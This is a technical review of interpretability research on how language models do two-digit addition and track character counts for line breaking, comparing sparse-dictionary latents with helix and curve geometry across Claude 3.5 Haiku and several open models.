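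The ones-digit path runs from "_6" and "_9" through "_6 + _9" to latents for totals ending in 5. Low- and medium-precision paths track the approximate size of the numbers and lead to latents for totals around 92. A total of roughly 92 that ends in 5 is almost certainly 95, since the nearest alternatives are 85 and 105. The paths combine in latents for totals ending in 95 and then in the output. Each label names a supernode that Ameisen and colleagues assembled by hand, so the full graph has more nodes than described here.

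### Why the graph needs lookup tables

Going straight from "_6" and "_9" to "the total ends in 5" would make a simpler graph. Ameisen and colleagues show that a latent cannot do this in one step. Suppose that information about the two numbers $x$ and $y$ reaches a latent separately and adds up in its pre-activation:

$$h(x,y) = u(x) + v(y) + c.$$

For any four numbers it follows that

$$h(x,y) + h(z,w) = h(x,w) + h(z,y),$$

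because both sides contain the same terms. If both values on the left are above the latent's threshold, at least one value on the right must be too. A latent that fires on $x+y$ and on $z+w$ therefore also fires on $x+w$ or on $z+y$. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. For example, a "sum = 5" latent that fires on 1+4 and 2+3 would also have to fire on 1+3 or 2+4, which are wrong.

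The "_6 + _9" latent satisfies the constraint. If two sums each pair a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, swapping their second numbers gives two more sums of the same kind. A sum latent in a later layer can take input from "_6 + _9", "_7 + _8" and other lookup-table latents. The constraint doesn't apply to the sum latent, because the lookup-table latents have already passed through a threshold and their activations are no longer a sum of $u(x)$ and $v(y)$.

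The constraint also sets the minimum size of an exact table. A latent that fires only on sums with one particular final digit can cover just one ordered pair of final digits. If it covered both 6+9 and 7+8, for example, it would also fire on at least one of 6+8 and 7+9. A complete table for final digits therefore needs 100 latents, even though the underlying rule is just addition modulo 10.

The proof assumes that attention and normalization are the same for all four sums, which is only approximately true in a real model. It also covers only ordinary neurons, which apply a nonlinearity to one weighted sum, and not the gated MLPs used in some models, where each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. Ameisen and colleagues treat lookup tables as a consequence of the architecture of both the model and the CLT. But a CLT trained on a model with gated MLPs would still obey the constraint, so it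 could contain lookup-table latents even if the model multiplied its inputs directly.

### Switching off parts of the circuit

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues flipped the sign of each supernode's activations and measured the effect on later supernodes and the answer. Flipping either final digit suppressed the whole ones-digit path and left the magnitude path mostly intact. Flipping the low-precision latents for either number had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that Haiku processes the final digit and the approximate size of the total separately.

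The answers are harder to explain. With "_6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9+9 does. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt". Suppressing "_6 + _9" spread the answer over a range of five, and suppressing the latents for totals ending in 95 spread it more widely.

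These experiments are less demanding than they look. With attention frozen, changing one latent also changes the latents it feeds directly, almost by construction, so only effects further downstream are a real test. Ameisen and colleagues also usually chose the layer where an intervention had the largest effect. In other experiments, they often had to push latents to large negative values before the output changed.

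The interventions also act on whole supernodes, so suppressing all the latents near 6 would disrupt the ones-digit path even if Haiku stored the final digit on a circle and the latents tiled it. The results support the two paths, but they can't show whether the latents or the circle is the better unit. A more informative experiment would move the digit from 6 to 7 and check whether the answer becomes 96.

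### The same circuit across 10,000 sums

Each graph covers only one sum, so Ameisen and colleagues also examined the prompt-independent virtual weights between latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. They used the latents' plots to interpret these connections, which generalize the pattern in the 36+59 graph, where add latents feed lookup-table latents, which feed sum latents. There are also shortcuts. For example, the "_6 + _9" latent directly promotes answers ending in 5. Almost no latent represents the complete answer until the last layers. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described neurons for arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules that jointly determine the answer. The virtual weights also show how such rules are connected. Ameisen and colleagues found similar but less precise families of latents in their 18-layer research model, which answered 98.6%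 of the sums correctly, compared with 100% for Haiku.

### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the shape of number representations instead of a dictionary. They modelled the residual stream at a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

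with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle is a helix, and they use the same word for a line combined with four circles. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the final digit.

They tested the helix on three open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B). In each test, they ran the model with the wrong first number, inserted the activation that the helix predicts for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. In GPT-J it rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for the same number of principal components. The helix's nine coordinates therefore carry most of the information GPT-J uses about the first number.

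Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles as one turns a clock hand, a method they call the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Formulas based on the helix also fit the inputs to individual neurons. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs with these formulas, GPT-J kept about 75% of its performance.

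They could not isolate how the MLPs build the new helix, but they suspect the MLPs use an identity such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, which requires multiplication. The lookup-table latents describe this step in Haiku. They are more specific about how two numbers combine, while the helix describes the numbers and their total much more briefly.

Replacing latents with vector-valued nodes would not remove the difficulty. Put the ten final digits on a circle, 36° apart, and let $u(\alpha)$ be the point at angle $\alpha$. A graph with linear edges would need two matrices such that

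$$u(\alpha+\beta) = M\,u(\alpha) + N\,u(\beta)$$

for every pair of digits. Averaged over the ten values of $\beta$, both $u(\beta)$ and $u(\alpha+\beta)$ vanish, which leaves $M\,u(\alpha)=0$ for every $\alpha$. By the same argument $N\,u(\beta)=0$, so no such matrices exist. Simply adding the points for 6 and 9, at 216° and 324°, gives a vector at 270°, but the correct digit 5 is at 180°. In the earlier two-circle example the angle of rotation was fixed, so one matrix was enough. In addition the second number sets the angle, so the graph needs an operation that multiplies two nodes, or a nonlinear step between them.

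### Where the two descriptions disagree

Ameisen and colleagues see their latents as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, and some of the latents' plots resemble those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons. They admit the CLT may not divide the computation in the simplest way. Some of the less important latents are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, which they suggest may be artifacts of a periodic representation. If so, giving each of these latents its own meaning would explain the CLT's dictionary more than the model.

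The helix also fails to describe some important latents in the Haiku graph, which respond to operands or totals that start with 9 or with 95. Ameisen and colleagues point out that these latents have no description in Fourier terms. A latent that promotes answers starting with 9, for example, promotes 9, the nineties and the nine hundreds, a set that is neither periodic nor limited to one rough magnitude. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a related limit in GPT-J, where the helix did worse than the same number of principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

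GPT-J's mistakes fit both accounts. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that the model was failing to carry, and they attribute these errors to output scores that rise and fall with a period of 10. In the account based on latents, the ones-digit path would be right and the magnitude path slightly off.

The comparison is also between different models, and the helix of the total had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) later identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of that model that use Fourier features to compute sums. Steering the model along these features required a scaling factor of 10, which suggests they may not fully control the later computation. Both approaches therefore have the weakness of needing large interventions.

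Periodic structure alone is weak evidence for the Clock algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic structure throughout models' number representations, but the geometry separates numbers linearly only with certain data, architectures, tokenizers and optimizers. Models trained from scratch on addition with single-token answers can use several strategies, and the representation they learn depends on the optimizer. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only single-token answers, so their interventions are stronger evidence for the Clock algorithm than the periodic patterns they started from.

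### Greater-than in GPT-2

In a simpler numerical task, GPT-2 Small is given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour to MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 latents on the same model and looked for this circuit.

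They drew a graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 latents with the strongest edges to each of the ten likeliest outputs. They then varied the starting year and measured which final years each latent promoted. The clearest examples divide the years very unevenly:

| Starting years with an effect | Effect on the predicted year |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Promotes years above about 60 |
| 6 to 14 | Promotes years from 10 to about 30, suppresses later ones |
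| 11 only | Promotes years around 11 |
| Below 27 | Promotes early years, suppresses later ones |
| Odd years | Promotes even years, suppresses odd ones |

Goodfire recovered the general greater-than behaviour but found a less tidy circuit than the 2023 study. The neurons in that study have a cut-off that changes with the starting year, whereas some of Goodfire's most influential latents hardly depend on the starting year. One promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90. Other latents cover such narrow ranges that they look like special-case lookups. The latents for parity and for multiples of 5 have no clear counterpart among the neurons.

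We would expect such narrow latents if the dictionary tiled an ordered variable, with each latent covering a small range of values. Goodfire suggests that other prompts would reveal many similar latents for other ranges. Engels and colleagues had found that the same model represents the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle, but Goodfire did not examine whether its latents lie along such a curve.

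Part of the difference comes from the choice of prompt, because Goodfire selected latents on one prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined results from many. A latent specific to 11 is easy to find on a prompt about 1711. Some ranges also depend on how they are measured. The latent that affects predictions only when the starting year is 11 fires before many numbers under 30 in ordinary text. Goodfire can't explain the mismatch and notes that its method of measuring output effects was designed for transformers, not CLTs. The narrow range therefore describes how this latent behaves on this task and may not be its general meaning.

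### What addition reveals about the choice of node

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses addition to illustrate how finely single latents can divide a computation, with a separate lookup-table latent for each sum. This slightly overstates how fine the division is, because the "_6 + _9" latent applies to 100 of the 10,000 sums even if it fires for only one order of the digits. The latent is still narrow, and an analyst who found only this latent on one prompt would have little reason to suspect a general rule for final digits.

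The units are also easier to interpret in arithmetic than elsewhere. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition latents from ordinary text examples, they mistook a "_6 + _9" latent for one that detects totals ending in 5, and had trouble distinguishing low-precision latents of different scales. The plots over all 10,000 sums revealed these mistakes, but no such plot exists for refusals or most other behaviour. Without one, an analyst could easily merge a lookup-table latent with the sum latent it feeds, which would hide the intermediate step that the parallelogram constraint requires.

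A natural unit should also reappear when someone retrains the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders trained from different random starting points. In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, roughly 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those corresponded to single neurons. With a million latents, only about 22,000 had a match. They did not test CLTs or lookup-table latents, so "_6 + _9" may well be stable. Until someone retrains the CLT and finds that latent again, the Haiku graph is better evidence for separate ones-digit and magnitude paths than for the particular latents that make them up.

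## The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku as ten latents and as one curve

For addition, the latents and the helix came from different studies of different models. Line breaking allows a closer comparison because Gurnee and colleagues described the character count in a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, both as latents and as a curve. Their October 2025 study also includes the kind of experiment that was missing for addition, in which they set the count to a chosen value and checked whether the output changed accordingly.

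### The line-breaking task

Lines in emails, source code and scanned articles often wrap at a fixed width. To predict where such a line ends, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the number the line can hold, and the length of the next word. None of these is explicit in the input, which is a list of integer tokens without character counts.

Gurnee and colleagues' main example is a passage with lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should output a newline first. If the passage gives the atomic number as 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

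For systematic tests, they removed all newlines from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within $k$ characters, for $k = 15, 20, \dots, 150$. Haiku adapts to every width, and by the third line of a passage it predicts newlines in the correct places with high probability.

### The graph for the aluminum prompt

In the attribution graph for this prompt, two latents for the current character count are active on the final word, "called". One fires when the count is between about 35 and 55, and the other when it is between about 45 and 65. Other latents represent the width of the previous line. Together with the count latents, they activate latents for the number of characters remaining.

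A separate path leads to a latent that promotes the word "aluminum". The two paths meet in a late latent that is active when the next word would make the line too long. This latent raises the probability of a newline, lowers that of "aluminum", and influences the output more than any other latent in the graph.

These latents come from a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reconstructs the residual stream at several layers. A CLT predicts only what the MLPs add, so it has no latents for what attention heads write, and attention heads do much of the counting in this task. The results therefore don't show how a CLT would divide the character count. Gurnee and colleagues have also shared transcoder graphs of a line-breaking prompt for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

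### Four descriptions of the count

Gurnee and colleagues describe Haiku's estimate of the character count in four ways:

| Description | How it gives the count | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten latents | Which latents are active, and how strongly | Finding the variable |
| Six-dimensional subspace | The activation's projection onto the subspace | Interventions |
| Curve in that subspace | The nearest point on the curve, with the projection's length as a measure of confidence | Understanding how the model builds and uses the count |
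| 150 probes | A probability for each count from 1 to 150 | Analysing individual attention heads |

To find the latents, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each latent's activation at every character count and looked for smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count. They found ten. The latents' ranges overlap, so two are active for most counts, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare the latents to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

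To find the subspace, they averaged the residual stream after layer 2 at each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six components accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. This percentage applies only to the averages, which leave out most of the other ways individual tokens differ, such as meaning and grammar.

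The averages form a helix-like curve in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone and averaged the results, the rebuilt curve stayed close to the original, with slight kinks near the latents' decoder directions. The latents work somewhat like the control points of a drawn curve, with the two or three active ones determining a position between them.

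The probes are classifiers trained on the residual stream to recognize each count. After layer 1, they are typically off by about 5 characters, so Haiku's estimate at this stage is approximate. This fits the wide ranges of the latents.

### Why an accurate linear probe does not make the count one-dimensional

A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a single direction is enough to read off the count quite accurately. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this $R^2$ would correspond to a typical error of about 5 characters.

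However, the regression shows only that one such direction exists. It doesn't show that the representation has no other directions. Consider an exact helix in which a count $c$ lies at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi c}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi c}{T},\ \tfrac{c}{T}\right).$$

A linear probe on the third coordinate would have an $R^2$ of 1, even though the helix needs three dimensions. If the counts cover less than one full turn, one could also recover the count from the angle alone, without the third coordinate. Later parts of the network could use the angle, the height or both, and the regression doesn't show which.

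Normalization makes neighbouring counts especially hard to tell apart on a single ray. If 150 values are equally spaced along the ray, starting one step from the origin, the last vector is 150 times as long as the first. Rescaling the vectors to similar lengths before each layer reads them would remove most of the difference between neighbouring counts. A curve avoids this problem because its points can lie in different directions at similar distances from the origin.

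### Where the ripples come from

The curve in Haiku has ripples, which show up most clearly in the similarities between counts. Vectors for neighbouring counts have high cosine similarity, but the similarity turns negative for counts further apart and positive again at still greater distances. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing" and found it in the average activations, the probes and the latents' decoders.

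Ringing follows from fitting many distinct values into few dimensions. The earlier construction of a curve that slides along itself, which reduces $n$ points on a circle to $k$ dimensions, shows why. Let $f(m)$ be the desired similarity between values that are $m$ steps apart, with a narrow peak at zero. The similarities form a matrix

$$X_{ij} = f(i-j).$$

The closest match in $k$ dimensions, measured by squared error, keeps the $k$ largest eigenvalues of $X$ and discards the rest. Each row of $X$ is the previous row shifted by one place, so the eigenvectors of $X$ are sine and cosine waves, and its eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of $f$, the amounts of each frequency that $f$ contains.

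A very narrow peak contains the low frequencies in nearly equal amounts. Five dimensions have room for a constant and the first two frequencies, which place a value at angle $\theta$ on the circle at

$$v(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\left(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\right).$$

The similarity between two values separated by an angle $\Delta$ is then

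$$s(\Delta) = \tfrac15\left(1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos2\Delta\right).$$

The similarity falls from 1 to 0 at 72°, reaches −0.25 at about 104°, returns to 0 at 144° and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. With three dimensions, which hold only the first frequency, it would not reach 0 until 120°. The second frequency makes nearby values easier to distinguish, but it also causes the rebound. It appears as ripples in a three-dimensional picture of the curve.

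A simulation by Gurnee and colleagues produced the same pattern without any Fourier analysis. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions, the curve looks like the seam of a baseball, a shape that also appears in language models' representations of colours, dates and years.

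The rippled representations that Gurnee and colleagues call optimal are optimal only for a given set of desired similarities. The derivation proves that the curve is the best approximation to a particular matrix $X$. It does not prove that training favours that matrix, though two observations support the idea. In later layers, the probes' peaks become narrower and the ringing becomes stronger, as the construction predicts. The Fourier components also explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The Fourier components fall short because the construction treats all counts alike, while Haiku represents higher counts less precisely.

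### Removing the count and replacing it

Gurnee and colleagues ran causal tests of whether Haiku uses this representation to break lines, which the curve and its ripples don't show. They first set the activation's components in the count subspace to zero at one early layer. The model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. As a baseline, they removed a random subspace of the same size.

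A subspace that contains the count could also contain other features in superposition, and deleting it would damage those too. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features to share the subspace. Deleting the subspace has little effect on tokens other than newlines, which supports their view.

The second test is more specific. On the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activation for the true count of 42 with the average for another count $c$:

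$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

They made this change at three adjacent early layers for "called". They made a matching change for "also", setting its count six characters lower to keep the line consistent. Changing the activation only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

This is stronger evidence than switching off a group of latents, because the intervention gives the variable a new value instead of destroying it. The averages may still differ in more than the character count. A token 80 characters into a line usually has more tokens between it and the last newline than a token 40 characters in, so substituting one average for the other changes both the character count and the token count. The published sweep also uses only one prompt.

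### The duality of latents and curve

The character count is an example of the duality of features and geometry. Multiplying each active latent's decoder vector by its activation and adding the results gives a point close to the curve. Applying the latents' encoders to a point on the curve shows which latents are active there. Each latent is an approximate local coordinate, useful over one stretch of the curve, and the count is a coordinate for the whole curve.

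The attention heads that compare the current count with the line width can be described either by a table of weights between count latents and width latents or by a transformation that turns one curve to line up with the other. The two descriptions also have matching flaws, since ringing along the curve is the same thing as interference between distant latents.

The match is close but not exact. The rebuilt curve has kinks. More importantly, the curve is made of averages at each count, so it leaves out anything else the latents respond to. For example, some count latents also depend on the line width, which a curve with one coordinate can't represent.

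The causal tests also intervene on the subspace rather than the latents. If the two descriptions are interchangeable, setting the ten latents to their typical values for a count of 30 should have the same effect on Haiku's output as moving the activation to the point for 30 on the curve. Comparing the two interventions would show how much the reconstruction error affects the output.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

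The way the ten latents divide the curve does not seem to depend only on the size of the dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of several sizes and found latents with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening at higher character counts. The angles between their decoders were also fairly consistent. They call this division canonical "in some sense" and take it as evidence against runaway tiling, the prediction that larger dictionaries will keep dividing a manifold into finer pieces.

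They suggest that the start of the line acts as a fixed point from which the ranges develop. If so, tilings should be less consistent for a circular variable such as the day of the week, which has no starting point. The comparison also covers only one model and one kind of dictionary.

The division was not completely stable, because three latents covered counts of about 20 to 45. One was active at every line width, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active near the end of the line. The dictionary had therefore split one stretch of the curve by a second variable. Such splitting adds nodes to a graph even if the tiling along the curve stays the same, and merging the three latents would discard information about line width.

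### From the graph to the curve

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the geometry using only probes and interventions, but didn't succeed. Some of their probes targeted quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to newlines or wrapped text, and reading the passages that activated them did not reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when Gurnee and colleagues measured them on the synthetic text, where they knew the character count and line width at every token.

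The graph and QK attribution then pointed to the comparison between the two variables. For one attention head, the most important latent on the earlier newline's side represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the most important latent on the current token's side represented a count of 35 to 50. Several count latents were often active together at different strengths, which suggested that they were pieces of a continuous curve. The researchers constructed the curves and studied how attention heads transform them only after this.

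### Open models in 2026

Anthropic does not publish Haiku's weights, so others can repeat the analysis only on different models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) did this for five model families, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, it trained a linear probe at every layer and applied PCA to the average activations at the best one:

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in top three components |
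|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (whole family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (whole family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

These results confirm the basic finding. The stronger models arrange the character count along a smooth, ordered curve in few dimensions, while GPT-2, which rarely predicts the newlines, has a less coherent curve. The largest GPT-2 model does far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size is not the main reason for the difference. T-Tech suspects differences in training data.

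The probe scores are a poor guide to how well a model predicts newlines. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher $R^2$ than Pythia-410m but predicts little more than half as many newlines correctly, so a readable count does not guarantee that a model can use it. The Gemma-3 family breaks lines well although the probe for its 4B model reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.491, which suggests that a count can still be useful when it is hard to read along one direction.

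T-Tech also found tiling in published SAEs for Llama, Gemma and GPT-2, where many latents had hill-shaped profiles with peaks spread over almost the whole line. For Llama and Gemma, projecting the activations onto the directions of selected latents preserved the curve almost perfectly. This is an easier test than Gurnee and colleagues' reconstruction from activations, because any subspace that contains the curve would pass it. Automatically generated labels often didn't describe what these latents track, much as Gurnee and colleagues had found when they read examples by hand.

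In the open models, the probes never performed best in the first two layers, whereas Haiku has an accurate count after layer 1. Three components usually captured most of the variance in the open models, compared with six in Haiku. The datasets may partly explain this second difference, since Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths and T-Tech used only one.

The single width also makes the shape harder to interpret. In three of the models, T-Tech fitted helices that complete one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150 characters of a full line. This period could be a property of the models or reflect the range of counts in the data. Repeating the fit on text wrapped at 80 characters would help distinguish these explanations.

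In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same period in Llama 3.1 8B, also with text wrapped at 150 characters. When they extended the range to 300 characters, their ideal helix captured 0.18 of the variance, down from 0.69. The model evidently does not continue the same helix for a second turn.

T-Tech's probes only measure correlation, but Todd and colleagues also tested whether Llama uses the count. The top three principal components at layer 5 accounted for 96.8% of the variance in the averages. Removing them raised the average line-breaking error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace made almost no difference. This confirms in an open model that the count subspace matters for line breaking.

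The evidence for the helix itself is weaker. Todd and colleagues also defined a three-dimensional space using probes for the helix's height and angle. Removing this space had little effect within the range of widths used to fit the probes, but it increased the error for wider lines. Llama's line breaking therefore depends most on directions other than those from which a helix can best be read.

In another experiment, they trained a small set of added weights to move Llama's activations closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error over all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. Training a single direction to match the count reduced the error almost as much, to 7.9 characters. Copying the improved helix into the original model only reduced the error to 12.9, so the training must also have changed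 something outside the helix. Most of the benefit seems to come from a more accurate count, and only a little from the curve's shape.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports the same geometric pattern in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the earlier study found in Haiku. The pattern appears in a mechanism that estimates how many tokens remain before a target length, for example when the model has to write a sentence of exactly twelve words. The two studies are not fully independent, because two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study.

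*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, by Bassi and Tomar, reports more mixed results for bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude in Gemma-2 and Qwen3 models. They found tiled one-dimensional curves when the value could be computed from the identity of the token. Variables that required information from several positions, or an understanding of the text's meaning, had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. The character count is an exception, because it is represented as a curve even though a model has to add up the lengths of many tokens to compute it.

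In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer from scratch to predict line breaks at one fixed width, which made it possible to see when the curve appears. The curve emerged fairly abruptly, at about the time the predictions became accurate. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve approached its final shape.

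## Line breaking described as rotations and sums of curves

To break lines, Haiku has to build the character count from token lengths, compare it with the line width and check whether the next word fits. Gurnee and colleagues describe each step geometrically. Some attention heads add nearly straight pieces together to form the curve that represents the count, other heads rotate that curve to line up with the curve for the line width, and a plane separates the cases that need a newline from those that don't.

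### Building the count from nearly straight pieces

The computation starts with the token embeddings, which encode token length. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a rough circle with an additional ripple. To count the characters in a line, Haiku has to add up the token lengths from the last newline to the current token. The outputs of attention heads affect this count about four times as much as the MLPs do, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis.

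An attention head cannot easily add, because it computes a weighted average of its inputs. The heads in layer 0 work around this by using the previous newline as a reference point. For the first $s$ tokens of a line, a head attends only to the newline. It then starts to spread its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of $r$. The share of attention on the newline therefore roughly indicates how far into the line the current token is.

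The head converts this into characters at about four per token. While it attends to the newline, it writes an estimate of roughly $4s$ characters. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the estimate is roughly $4(s+r)$. The head also raises or lowers the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. One head in layer 0 attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. Taking eight as the limit, its estimates run from about 16 to 48 characters, so it does little to distinguish 60 characters from 100. Other heads have different values of $s$ and $r$ and cover other parts of the line.

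Each layer-0 head writes almost along a single ray. If head $h$ writes in direction $u_h$ with a strength $g_h(c)$ that depends on the count $c$, the total is

$$v(c) = \sum_h g_h(c)\,u_h.$$

A single head can move the total only along a straight line, but several heads can bend its path if their strengths change at different character counts. Suppose one head's strength rises between 0 and 40 characters and then levels off, while a second head's strength rises only between 40 and 80. The total first moves along $u_1$ and then turns to follow $u_2$. If the two ranges overlap, the corner becomes a smooth bend.

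The combined output of five layer-0 heads predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, typical errors would be about 11 and 7.5 characters. The layer-1 heads also use the first estimate from layer 0. Their individual outputs are already curved, and adding them makes the count more precise. Haiku seems to compute the line width similarly, by counting the characters between adjacent newlines with a partly different set of heads.

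### Rotating the count onto the line width

Newline tokens have their own latents for the width of the line that has just ended. To compare the width with the current count, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for the width, matching those for the count. They then measured how attention heads relate the two sets. A head multiplies the current token's vector by a query matrix $W_Q$ and an earlier token's vector by a key matrix $W_K$. The dot product of the results gives the attention score. For the probe $p_i$ of count $i$ and the probe $w_k$ of width $k$, the corresponding score is

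$$S_{ik} = (W_Q\,p_i)^{\top}(W_K\,w_k).$$

Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the residual stream, the probe for count $i$ is most similar to the probe for the same width, $k = i$, but the maximum cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Multiplying the probes by the matrices of one particular head raises the maximum to close to 1 and shifts the best match to a slightly larger width, $k = i + \epsilon$. When the matrices come from a random head in the same layer, the two sets of probes are almost unrelated.

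Gurnee and colleagues call the first head a boundary head. It rotates the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the head attend to the newline when the line is nearly full. The same rotation works for any line width and when another separator, such as a double newline or a vertical bar, ends each line. The QK part of the head compares the positions, and the OV part copies whichever separator the text uses.

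A single boundary head is not enough to tell how much room remains. One of the heads has similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, as it would if its response peaked about halfway between them and fell off on both sides. Haiku uses three such heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. Their outputs vary most over different ranges:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining over which its output varies most |
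|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
| Head 1 | 10 to 20 |
| Head 2 | 5 to 15 |

Each boundary head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but the outputs sum to a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. Haiku also sums head outputs to build the character count in layer 0. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that others must exist to supply the curvature. They also found sets of about three boundary heads in other layers.

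They tested the two-dimensional subspace in the same way as the character count. Removing it substantially increased the loss only where the next token was a newline. On the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activation for the true number of characters remaining with the average for another number, which changed the newline prediction. This test is more direct evidence for the characters-remaining variable than for the three separate rotations, because the intervention changes the heads' combined result.

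### Why one dimension is not enough

If Haiku represented the count and the width as lengths along single directions, a head could only scale or shift them. The attention score would have the form $(ai+b)(ck+d)$. For a fixed width, this is linear in $i$, so it can't peak at a chosen distance from the end of the line. On a circle, a rotation by an angle $\delta$ gives a score of $\cos(\theta_k - \theta_i - \delta)$, which is highest at one offset between width and count.

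However, this argument doesn't rule out every comparison between one-dimensional counts. If the query and key also contain constant terms, the head can compute

$$(i,\,1)\cdot(1,\,-k) = i-k,$$

which rises as the line fills up and reaches zero at the same point for every width. A model could therefore detect an approaching boundary with one direction for each variable and a constant. It couldn't build heads that respond most strongly at 5 or 15 characters from the end, which is how Haiku estimates the space remaining.

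The need for resolution is a stronger reason to use more dimensions, because normalization makes counts on a single ray hard to tell apart. A straight line that misses the origin is only slightly better. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it covers at most 180° as seen from the origin, so 150 counts would average at most about 1.2° apart. The number of characters remaining has a smaller range, which may be why two dimensions are enough for it.

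### A plane for the final decision

Haiku must then compare the space remaining with the length of the next word. In the aluminum example, the line has room for 8 more characters, but the word and the space before it need 9. Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90% of the way through the model and averaged them for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token. For values from 1 to 15, the averages for each variable lie on a gently curved line, and the two lines are in nearly orthogonal subspaces.

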